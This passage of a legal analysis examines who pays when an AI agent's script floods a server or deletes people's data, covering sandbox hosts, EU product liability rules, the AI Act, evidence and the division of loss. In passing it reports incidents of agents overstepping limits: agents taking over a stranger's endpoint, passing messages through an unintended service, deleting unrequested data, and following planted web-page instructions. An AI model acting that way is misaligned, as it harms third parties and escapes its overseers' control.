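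The hotel chain could also call the default a design defect and claim strict product liability. California's test is attractive to claimants because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The host would argue that it sells a service, and that a general-purpose computer isn't defective because a customer ran a bad program on it. Even if that argument failed, the chain might still be unable to recover its lost profits, so a product claim would be worth more to a hospital patient hurt by a disabled system.

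### Ignored complaints and the problem of monitoring

Once a host receives a specific complaint, it has reason to suspect harm. The claimant would argue that the host owned the machine, could stop the program and knew of a reason to do so. This argument resembles the restatement's rule about people who let others use their property, but that rule requires the owner to be present and protects mainly against deliberate harm and bodily injury. A court would have to extend the rule to cover a remote host and an accidental flood of traffic.

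In an extreme case in 2009, the FTC persuaded a federal court to shut down Pricewert, a web host that it accused of recruiting criminals as customers, ignoring requests to remove their material and moving them to new internet addresses to avoid detection. Pricewert later had to give up about $1.08 million. An ordinary host that takes three days to read its email has done nothing comparable, but an outsider in a state that recognises the duty could still call the delay negligent.

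The Capital One breach shows that a host can warn a customer without inspecting anybody's data. *Edmondson* alleges that Amazon received a note warning that outsiders could reach the credentials service through an open connection, and that Amazon alerted the bank on 20 May 2019. Passing on a warning takes little effort, but this one came nearly two months after the main theft, and the bank discovered the breach only after another tip in July. If a program were still doing damage, a careful host would also need to follow up if the customer didn't reply, and the hosts' standard terms set no deadline for doing so.

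Monitoring for abuse is much harder than responding to complaints. Suppose a host runs 10 million sandboxes and one in 100,000 does harm. Its detector catches 99 percent of the harmful sandboxes but also flags 0.1 percent of the others. The host will catch 99 of the 100 harmful sandboxes and get about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of the alerts will be genuine, and spending ten minutes on each alert will take nearly 1,700 hours.

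Inspection also gives a host knowledge that can be used against it, and if the host advertises its monitoring, people may claim that it took on a duty to protect them. Customers choose hosts partly for confidentiality. E2B lets them run sandboxes in their own cloud accounts, where it receives only aggregate processor and memory figures and some management traffic. In its private-cloud version, no data leaves the customer's systems. E2B could not meet a duty to inspect code in these deployments without giving up the confidentiality it had sold.

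Monitoring connections avoids most of these problems. A host can count a sandbox's requests to each destination without reading their contents, and a simple threshold would have flagged the travel agency's script. A stealthy break-in would be much harder to detect this way, so it would be unreasonable to expect the same vigilance from the host in both cases.

### Customers the host can't identify

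Anyone with an email address can usually open a sandbox account in minutes, and Modal offers new users $30 of free computing. If a criminal used a free account to attack a company, the victim could allege that the host had carelessly supplied a tool to someone it had not checked.

In 2003, two state supreme courts differed on whether a business owes a duty of care to a non-customer harmed by someone it served. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch*, an online investigation service sold a stalker the workplace address of Amy Boyer, whom he then killed. New Hampshire's court held that the service had to take reasonable care before selling personal information about her. In *Huggins v. Citibank*, banks issued credit cards to an impostor in Kenneth Huggins's name. South Carolina's court held that the banks owed Huggins no duty because he wasn't their customer.

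A sandbox host is more like the banks than like Docusearch, which sold information about a particular woman and so knew who was at risk. A host opening an account has no idea whom its customer might attack. It can also argue that a passport check would not have prevented an accident by a respectable operator. But if an anonymous customer disappears, the victim may have nobody else to sue, and a court may then be more sympathetic to a claim against the host. Lawmakers have considered requiring identity checks for this reason.

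### Modal and the hotel chain's host

| Possible fault | Modal in July | The host in the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failed | No | No |
| Unsafe defaults | Incoming access closed and outbound access open by default | Outbound access open, with no limit on requests to one site |
| Ignored complaints | No publicly known complaint before the attack ended | Only if the hotel chain complained and the host did nothing |
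| Unknown customer | Customer not publicly identified, but Modal may know who it is | The operator holds a paid account |

Modal's position is stronger than Amazon's was in 2019, because Amazon's critics could point to a protection that its rivals had and it lacked, while Modal's customer had to turn a protection off. An identity check would not have helped, because Modal would have checked the customer and not OpenAI's agents.

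Hugging Face's best argument would be that Modal could have required explicit confirmation before allowing an open endpoint together with wide outbound access. Modal could probably see both settings without reading the customer's program. But many ordinary websites also accept anonymous visitors and contact other services, and before July few hosts would have treated these settings as a sign of danger.

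The customer's share of the blame depends partly on which controls Modal offered at the time. Modal's networking documentation describes limiting a sandbox to approved domains, but its autumn guide to sandboxes described domain filtering as still in development. If customers could not yet do this in July, Modal would find it harder to blame this customer for leaving outbound access too wide. Modal could still point to its other controls, including the option to block all outbound access. The attack also made similar attacks easier to foresee, so if agents take over another open endpoint next year, a host that kept the same settings will have to explain why.

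The host in the hotel example would probably owe nothing for the first day. Its isolation worked, it had documented its open outbound access, and it had no relationship with the chain. A specific complaint would weaken that defence for the second day, because the host would then know who was being harmed and from which sandbox. In New Jersey, where *People Express* lets identifiable victims claim for lost business, the chain might recover some of that day's $250,000. In California the financial-loss rule would probably still defeat the claim, even if the host had read the complaint and ignored it.

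## What do the European Union's new product liability rules change?

The new rules let a person claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI agent without proving that anyone was careless, and no contract can take that right away. The person will often be able to claim against the model vendor too, and perhaps the sandbox host. The hotel chain cannot claim under these rules, which compensate only human beings and do not cover lost income on its own.

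### Software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985, and each member state must write it into its own law. It covers products that a company first supplies, or first uses commercially, in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

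Under the directive, software is a product whether it is installed on the customer's device or runs in the cloud, including when customers pay by subscription. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes attached to EU laws, courts should also treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product.

The recitals say that information is not a product, and they count "the mere source code of software" as information. A model vendor might therefore argue that its model only produced text. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a column's harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the reader in that case had to act on the advice. When an agent writes a script and runs it, the software causes damage through its execution, and the recitals treat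 that kind of damage as a reason for covering software.

The start date leaves it unclear which rules cover agents already on sale. An operator that launched its agent in October 2026 will argue that the 1985 rules apply, even to an accident in 2028. The injured person could answer that EU product law usually applies such dates to each item sold, so a subscription bought in 2027 falls under the new rules. Nobody knows whether courts will apply that approach to a service that all customers share. The injured person could also argue that the operator has since substantially modified the software, which makes it a new product. Switching to a more capable model might qualify if the change increased the danger and went beyond what the operator's original risk assessment foresaw.

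Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If an operator builds a volunteer's free library into its agent and a fault in the library destroys someone's files, the volunteer is not liable, but the operator is liable as if it had written the library. E2B publishes its sandbox code but also sells a service that runs it, so the exemption would not protect the paid service. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid products is harder to classify, because a court could see the gift as research or as marketing.

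### Which companies count as manufacturers?

| Party | Likely position | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (the travel agency) | A user, with no liability under the directive | It becomes a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name or builds one for its business |
| Operator | Manufacturer of the agent | Little, if it launched the agent after 8 December 2026 |
| Model vendor | Manufacturer of a component | It can blame the design of the agent |
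| Sandbox host | Provider of a "related service", which counts as a component | A court might see only a plain service, which is outside the directive |

The operator is a manufacturer under the plainest part of the definition because it develops the agent. A company that puts its own name on someone else's agent is also a manufacturer, as *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, warns businesses that resell agents. Andrew, the Australian who built an agent to book his gym classes, would not be liable under the directive even if he lived in Europe, because he did not use the agent in a business.

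A component can be intangible, and it need only be "integrated into, or inter-connected with" the product, so a model that the agent calls over the internet counts as one. The model's vendor is liable if a defect in the model makes the agent defective. The operator is also liable for that defect, because it chose to connect the model. The vendor's best defence is that the defect lies in the agent's design or in the operator's instructions to the vendor. That defence would probably succeed in the hotel example, where the agent had no limit on requests.

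How the directive treats the sandbox host is less clear. The directive does not apply to services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. An agent that runs its code in a rented sandbox cannot run code without it, and the operator chose the host and wrote the code that connects the agent to it.

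The host would have a weak case for comparing itself to an internet provider. The recitals exclude internet access from related services because it is not within a manufacturer's control, but the operator can configure the sandbox or move to a competitor. The host has a better argument when a developer rents an empty sandbox and runs a personal script in it, because the sandbox is then not a component of any product.

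The related-service reading fits the text best, though no court has tested it. A claimant could instead argue that the sandbox is itself a product, because the software that isolates customers from one another is still software when supplied through the cloud. But customers pay mainly to use a machine, and the rule excluding services would mean very little if every cloud service that relied on software were a product.

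This classification matters most when isolation fails and a stranger's program deletes a consumer's files. If the isolation holds, the claimant must identify another way the sandbox was unsafe, and the host might also invoke the Digital Services Act's protection for hosting.

Many of these companies are American. If a manufacturer is established outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. An agent sold directly over the internet may have no importer. But the EU's AI Act requires foreign vendors of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, and the directive's definition of a representative seems wide enough to cover the one appointed under the Act. A European reseller becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

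### When is an agent defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test concerns safety rather than usefulness, an agent that reports the wrong prices is not defective for that reason alone, but one that deletes strangers' files probably is.

Operators can no longer defend themselves by showing that a harmful step came from the model, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings also do not make an unsafe product safe, so the standard disclaimer that agents make mistakes protects operators less.

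A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person when a defect also contributed to the harm. If a criminal hid instructions on a web page and the agent followed them, the operator would have to pay in full, provided that the vulnerability made the agent less safe than people could expect. Under negligence law, the operator could argue that the criminal's act broke the causal chain.

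A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. That defence does not cover software the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. An operator that runs its agent on its own servers keeps control the whole time. If the model vendor changes its model with the operator's consent and the agent then begins deleting files, the operator is liable alongside the vendor, even though its own code has not changed. The operator is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

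*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that proving a defect in a complex, adaptive system will still raise problems of interpretation. If an agent wrongly deletes a stranger's files once in ten million jobs, a court could call the deletion a malfunction or decide that the public accepts rare failures in any software. The directive lists circumstances for courts to weigh but gives no acceptable failure rate. It also does not require the claimant to describe a safer design, which American claimants often have to do.

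### What can people recover?

Only human beings can claim compensation, and the table lists the kinds of harm they can claim for. An insurer that has paid the injured person can take over the claim, and an organisation can sue on behalf of many people.

| What the script does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the hotel chain $500,000 in bookings | No | The chain is a company, and the loss is purely financial |
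| Costs a self-employed guesthouse owner her bookings | No | She is a person, but the loss is still purely financial |
| Destroys the laptop she uses for work and at home | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| Erases the booking files on that laptop | No | Data used for work is excluded, even if she also uses it privately |
| Erases a consumer's private photographs | Yes | The data is not used for professional purposes |
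| Copies those photographs and publishes them | No | A leak is not destruction, though data protection law may help |
| Disables a fire alarm, so that a guest is hurt | Yes | Personal injury, including the income lost as a result |

The hotel chain's claim would fail even if it met every other requirement. The directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it is also a company and the July agents predate the new rules. Consumers face the same limit on financial losses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. A customer whose agent sent money to the wrong account would have no claim under the directive.

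The new rules are more generous to claimants for the harm they cover. Under the 1985 directive, a claimant bore the first €500 of property damage. The new directive has no minimum, and the law firm Covington (2025) expects this and the other changes to lead to more claims.

### The same accident with a consumer's photographs

In a variation on this example, the hotel chain lets guests store holiday photographs in an online album. The script sends a request that deletes the album of a guest in Vilnius, Lithuania, instead of flooding the booking server. She has no copies and pays a specialist €1,800 to recover the pictures. The operator launched its agent in 2027.

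Her loss qualifies, and she can recover the cost of restoring the data, though she would have had no material loss if the chain had restored the album free of charge from a backup. The operator might argue that the pictures were business data because a hotel company stored them. It is more natural to classify them by how she used them, since otherwise almost nothing that consumers keep in the cloud would qualify. She can claim for distress only if Lithuanian law allows it.

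She must then find a defendant. The chain's logs might show only an internet address belonging to the sandbox host. The directive's disclosure rules apply to defendants, while national law governs evidence from third parties, so she may need a Lithuanian court order, or a plausible claim against the host, to learn the operator's name. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product's launch.

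Once she has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the operator to disclose relevant evidence. That could include the agent's instructions, the script, the activity logs and the results of safety tests. The operator may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. She would be much more likely to get the logs than the model itself.

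She still has the burden of proving the damage, the defect and the link between them, but several presumptions help her. The court presumes a defect if:

- the operator fails to disclose the evidence;
- the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A price-collecting agent that deletes a stranger's album looks like an obvious malfunction. If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

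If none of this works, she can rely on a rule for technically complex cases. When proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why that makes her case hard to prove. The operator can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the chain's staff deleted the album before the script ran.

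The operator's remaining defence would be that even the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not just its own, could not have revealed the defect. That would be difficult to argue by 2027, because incidents such as the PocketOS deletion had already shown that agents can destroy data nobody asked them to touch. The operator could ask the court to reduce the award if the guest herself was careless, but not if the hotel chain was, because the chain is a third party.

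If the model was defective too, the operator and the vendor are jointly and severally liable, and she can collect the full €1,800 from either. The directive bans any contract term or national law that limits a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so neither can rely on a liability cap, a disclaimer or a clause in the hotel chain's terms. If the script deletes 3,000 such albums, the claims come to €5.4 million at €1,800 each, and the operator cannot use its contracts to reduce them.

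The contracts still matter after the guests have been compensated. A company that pays may seek reimbursement from the others under national law. The ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so a vendor that paid the €5.4 million could try to enforce the operator's indemnity. An operator that paid could seek the vendor's share, but the vendor's liability cap would apply. At fees of $5,000 a month, the cap would limit recovery to about 1 percent of the €5.4 million.

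The operator has one argument against the cap. The directive expressly upholds a waiver of recourse in favour of a small software supplier, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The operator could argue that this rule would be unnecessary if every supplier were free to obtain one, so large model vendors can't rely on a waiver. The vendor would answer, with more support from the text, that the directive leaves recourse to national law and that the special rule only guarantees small firms a protection that larger ones may or may not get.

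### How far have member states got?

Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

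If the guest lived in a state that had missed the deadline, she would have to use the old rules, which her courts would interpret in line with the new ones as far as they could. In *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994), a woman signed up for an English course at Milan's central railway station and tried to cancel, as an EU directive allowed. Italy had not put the directive into its law, and the Court of Justice held that she could not rely on it against a private company. The guest might also have a claim against the state for its delay.

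The national laws implementing the directive will not be identical. Member states generally may not make their rules stricter or looser than the directive, but they have some choice about whether to allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed looser wording for the "excessive difficulties" rule, which may go further than the directive allows.

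### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The hotel chain has to rely on national fault law, which the European Commission had planned to adapt to AI. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided that December not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Claims based on fault therefore fall under each country's tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

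Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. They would also have presumed that a defendant's proven fault caused what the AI system did, if that was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, courts would have presumed causation only if they found it excessively difficult to prove.

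These rules would have done little for the hotel chain, although companies could have used them and they covered any loss that national law compensates. A price-collecting agent is unlikely to be high-risk, so the chain probably could not have used the disclosure rule to get the operator's logs. The presumption of causation would have applied only after the chain had proved fault, and causation is easier for the chain to prove than fault because the flood came from the script. The proposal also left national limits on financial loss in place, so the chain would still have lost in Germany. The proposal would have helped more in a case like the July attack, where it is hard to connect a staff decision to a step an agent took days later.

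Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the withdrawn proposal's return in a debate on 22 October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and pointed to the AI Act and the new product rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

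### What does the AI Act give an injured person?

The AI Act imposes duties along the supply chain but gives injured people no right to damages. Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, has raised this objection with those who call the Act sufficient, arguing that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

The AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them. Vendors of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control and cyberattacks under the voluntary code of practice that helps vendors comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the office has since asked several companies for information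 about their safety practices.

Companies that provide high-risk AI systems have the heaviest duties, such as managing risks, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. Businesses that use those systems must follow the instructions and monitor how the systems work. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose, takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share technical documents and known failures unless, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk purpose.

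A company that supplies tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. This rule could require a sandbox host to cooperate with an operator, but not with an injured outsider.

Most of these duties would not apply to the travel agency's agent. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive areas such as education, employment and justice. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 might widen the category by counting a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough when such uses are foreseeable. An operator that sells one agent for every kind of office work could therefore have high-risk duties without planning for them.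 The main duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The AI Act can still help an injured person indirectly. If the guest in Vilnius showed that the agent lacked legally required logs, the court would presume a defect, provided the requirement was meant to protect against her kind of loss. In Germany, breaking a law that protects a particular group of people can itself lead to liability, even for financial loss alone. The hotel chain could argue that the AI Act is such a law. The operator would answer that the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, not a hotel's booking revenue.

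## How is fault proved and the loss divided, and can anyone pay?

The hotel chain's own logs will show that someone flooded its server. But the companies it wants to sue hold most of the records that show who was careless, and some of those records last only days. If the chain proves its case but the operator is bankrupt, it can collect either the whole $500,000 or only half, depending on the jurisdiction. Insurance may not cover the shortfall, because many policies were written for human attackers or human mistakes.

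### Which records show who was careless

The internet address in the chain's log usually leads to the host or its cloud supplier. But a host can send many sandboxes' traffic through one public address. In that case, only the port number distinguishes one sandbox's connections from another's, and ordinary web server logs often leave it out.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could prove | How it can disappear |
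|---|---|---|---|
| The request and later messages | Requester, operator | Whether the agency asked for something risky or heard of the trouble | Either deletes old conversations |
| The agent's instructions and settings | Operator | Whether the agent had a limit on requests | A new version overwrites the old one |
| Prompts and model output | Operator, model vendor | Whether the model or the operator chose the pace of requests | The vendor deletes them on schedule |
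| The script and its files | Host, while the sandbox exists; operator, if it saved copies | What the code did | The sandbox closes |
| Connection records | Host, its cloud supplier | Which sandbox contacted the server | The storage period ends |
| Account details | Host, model vendor | Who the operator is | The customer gave a false name |

No general rule sets how long these companies must keep such records. For businesses that build on its models, OpenAI has normally deleted prompts and outputs within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise, and it lets some customers arrange to have none stored. AWS shows customers 90 days of account activity by default, but it keeps the logs their programs write indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. If a hotel chain took six weeks to trace the flood, the vendor might already have deleted its copy, leaving only the operator's.

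Files in a sandbox can vanish much sooner. AWS's code sandbox closes after 15 minutes by default, which deletes the script unless the operator's software has copied it elsewhere. Stopping the harm can also destroy the evidence. Hugging Face retrieved logs from the Modal sandbox while the July attack was still under way, and if the host had deleted the sandbox, those logs might have been deleted too. A host that can pause a sandbox could cut its connection and keep its contents. OpenAI similarly lost evidence when its repairs on 5 July wiped the agents' message board.

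An operator has good reason to log everything, even though the logs can be used as evidence against it, because it would need them to rebut the inference that nobody was watching the job.

### Getting the records before they go

In the United States, the hotel chain can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let it subpoena the host for the account holder's name. Copyright owners often use this method to identify internet subscribers. The script is harder to get from the host. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" to disclose what customers store with them, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court relied on the Act to stop Apple from subpoenaing a website publisher's email provider for his emails. The chain would probably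 get the operator's identity and some connection records from the host, and then have to demand the script from the operator.

Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can remedy the harm when a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. The court can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Courts would rarely penalise a party for deleting records on its usual 30-day schedule before anyone complained.

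As soon as the flood begins, the chain should therefore write to every company it can identify and ask it to keep its records. A letter doesn't have the force of a court order, but a company that deletes records after receiving one will find it hard to argue that the deletion was innocent. Police have a stronger tool, because the Stored Communications Act lets the government require hosts to preserve records for 90 days and renew that requirement once.

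Fifteen state attorneys general sent a letter of this kind after the July attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (4 August 2026) reports that the group, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including the use of "any other accounts or services". Those words cover OpenAI's records of the Modal sandbox. But the letter does not bind Modal or the customer whose application the agents took over, and either might hold the only copy of some logs.

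The attorneys general also told OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Logs show what the agents did. The protection for employees could matter as much, because the lawsuits over the attack depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff knew, and staff can testify about conversations that no system recorded.

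The letter came about three weeks after the attack ended. If the agents had belonged to an ordinary customer of a vendor that keeps records for 30 days, the vendor's records of the first day, 9 July, would have been deleted on 8 August, days after the letter came.

Courts can override such deletion schedules. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright case. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. It no longer had to keep new outputs after that September. A judge would be less likely to issue such a broad order for one hotel chain, which needs the records of a single account.

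### When several companies' agents share the work

Suppose the operator's agent had passed the travel agency's job to a data company's agent, which then asked a third company's agent to write the script. The first agent asked for "current" prices. The second turned this into a request for continuous updates, and the third wrote a loop with no pause in it. No single step looks reckless, and each company has logs of only its own part.

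Agents rarely record what they hand to one another, so the injured party can't show which company's agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. An operator may not even know which other agents worked on its behalf. Srinivasan regards this gap as the central difficulty in making several companies pay for such an accident.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. The hotel chain could use that rule if two operators had both been careless, only one of their agents had caused the flood, and the chain sued them both. The rule would not help if only one operator had been careless and the chain did not know which.

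Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a record of every handoff that identifies the agent that acted and its developer, and includes the agent's instructions and output. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to the developer. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has already published standard ways to record agents' actions, and NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. But no law requires companies to use such tools.

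In this example, a handoff record would solve the chain's problem by showing where "current" became "continuous". A court would still need experts to say whether the data company should have tested for that mistake. The proposal would have helped less in July, because a duty to log official handoffs would not have captured the messages the agents passed through a package service not built for messaging, or the work they did through a stranger's account.

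### What 9,001 incidents show about who was responsible

Public records of AI accidents often leave out the responsible company. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents dated January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and the news articles it cited, identify who held each position in the supply chain, and support every label with a quotation.

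The categories come largely from the EU's AI Act. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, a provider puts the system on the market under its own name, and an upstream provider supplies the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. In the hotel example, the travel agency would probably be the deployer and the operator the provider. The model vendor and the sandbox host would each be an upstream provider only if its own component failed or the harm occurred through it.

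A person checked 100 of the incidents and agreed closely with the model, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A second model re-coded a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed more on providers (0.86 to 0.92) than on deployers (0.66 to 0.84), so readings of the same articles can differ over who was using a system.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not report how many incidents they traced to each position. They were studying whether companies had warned investors about the risks that materialised, so they limited their sample to the 1,901 incidents in which a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had made filings both before and after it happened. OpenAI is not registered, although it is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The figures therefore can't show whether vendors or operators cause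 more harm.

An injured person often starts without a known defendant. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse, about 45 percent, the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system. Companies also seldom disclose incidents themselves, and reported only 33 of the 1,901 in their own filings. Counting upstream providers added just 53 incidents, but this is weak evidence that component suppliers are rarely involved, because many are private companies, which the SEC data omit.

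Companies were also less likely to have warned investors when they were using someone else's system. A company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58 percent of incidents where it was only the provider, 38 percent where it was both provider and deployer, and 24 percent where it was only the deployer. Disclosing a risk doesn't mean a company is insured against it, but the pattern suggests that businesses in the travel agency's position think least about paying for an AI accident.

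### Dividing $500,000 when the operator is bankrupt

Suppose the hotel chain has identified everyone involved and overcome the rule against claims for financial loss alone. A court finds the operator 50 percent at fault, the travel agency 20 percent, the model vendor 20 percent and the host 10 percent. These shares are assumptions, and a real court might well assign no fault to the agency or the host. The operator has no money and no insurance.

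Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The chain collects $100,000 from the agency, $100,000 from the vendor and $50,000 from the host, but loses the $250,000 owed by the insolvent operator. Under joint and several liability, it collects all $500,000, and the solvent parties divide the operator's share.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Bears in the end under joint and several liability |
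|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (insolvent) | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Requester (the travel agency) | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Model vendor | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Sandbox host | 10% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| **Hotel chain collects** | | **$250,000** | **$500,000** |

The last column divides the loss in proportion to the solvent parties' fault. Together they were 50 percent at fault, so the agency bears 20/50 of the $500,000, or $200,000, and the host bears 10/50, or $100,000. A California appeals court adopted this method in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983). Every solvent party pays twice what it would under several liability.

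The chain would probably demand the whole sum from whichever company could pay fastest. If that was the host, it would have to pay $500,000 despite being only 10 percent at fault, then seek $200,000 each from the agency and the vendor. If the agency were also insolvent, the host would recover only $333,333 from the vendor and bear the other $166,667 itself.

The result depends heavily on where the case is heard. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as lost income. Florida has largely abolished it. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant more than 50 percent responsible, so it would not cover an operator at exactly 50 percent, and the chain would collect $250,000. England lets the claimant collect the full loss from any one wrongdoer, while Australian states generally divide claims for financial loss by share of fault.

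Where liability is several, defendants gain from blaming people who are not in court. Suppose a criminal had planted the instructions that made the agent flood the server, and the jury put 40 percent of the fault on that unknown person. The chain's recovery would fall by $200,000 more or less automatically. Texas expressly lets defendants name an unknown criminal as a person at fault. Defendants could not assign a share of fault to the agent, because it is not a person.

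The chain's own conduct could reduce its damages under either rule. If it was 10 percent at fault for having no protection against ordinary traffic surges, most American courts would cut the award to $450,000 before dividing it.

Settlements also change the shares. In California, a defendant that settles in good faith is free from the other defendants' claims for contribution, and its payment reduces what they owe. If the vendor settled early for $50,000, the agency would owe $300,000 of the remaining $450,000 and the host $150,000. A vendor with good lawyers and available cash can therefore pay much less than its share, provided the judge accepts the sum as reasonable.

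### Why the operator's indemnity fails the host

In this example, the operator has agreed by contract to indemnify the host against claims arising from the operator's use of the sandbox. Under the contract, the operator owes the host the full $100,000 plus the host's legal costs. But the host needs the indemnity only because the operator is insolvent, and an insolvent operator can't honour it.

The host would have to join the operator's other unsecured creditors. If they received five cents on the dollar, the host would recover $5,000 of its $100,000. But American bankruptcy law disallows a reimbursement claim by someone who shares the debtor's liability if the claim is still contingent when the court rules on it, so a host still fighting the chain's lawsuit at that point would recover nothing from the operator.

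The vendor's indemnity would fail in the same way. The standard contracts put most of the risk on the operator, but that protects its suppliers only against losses the operator can afford. When a small operator causes a large loss, whom an outsider sues and the local rule on joint liability matter more than the contracts.

A host could protect itself by requiring operators to carry liability insurance that also covers the host. Amazon already requires this of merchants whose sales on its site exceed a certain level. Checking insurance certificates would be awkward for a sandbox host that opens accounts in minutes, but it could ask for them only from customers who want thousands of sandboxes with open outbound access.

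### What existing insurance covers

If the operator has insurance, claimants may be able to recover from its insurer. Under the UK's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, someone injured by an insolvent company can claim directly from its liability insurer, and many American states let a claimant with an unpaid judgment do something similar. Whether the insurer owes anything depends on the policy.

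Commercial general liability insurance covers injury and property damage, and the standard US wording counts loss of use of undamaged property as property damage. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), a federal appeals court required an insurer to defend an online advertising company against a man who alleged that its software had made his computer freeze. The operator could argue that the chain likewise lost the use of its server.

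In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI. Such a clause would very likely apply to a flood caused by a script that a model wrote.

Technology errors and omissions insurance fits the hotel example better, because it covers financial losses caused by faulty technology services. But these policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by contract. The operator's insurer might therefore pay the hotel chain but refuse to cover what the operator owes the host under the indemnity.

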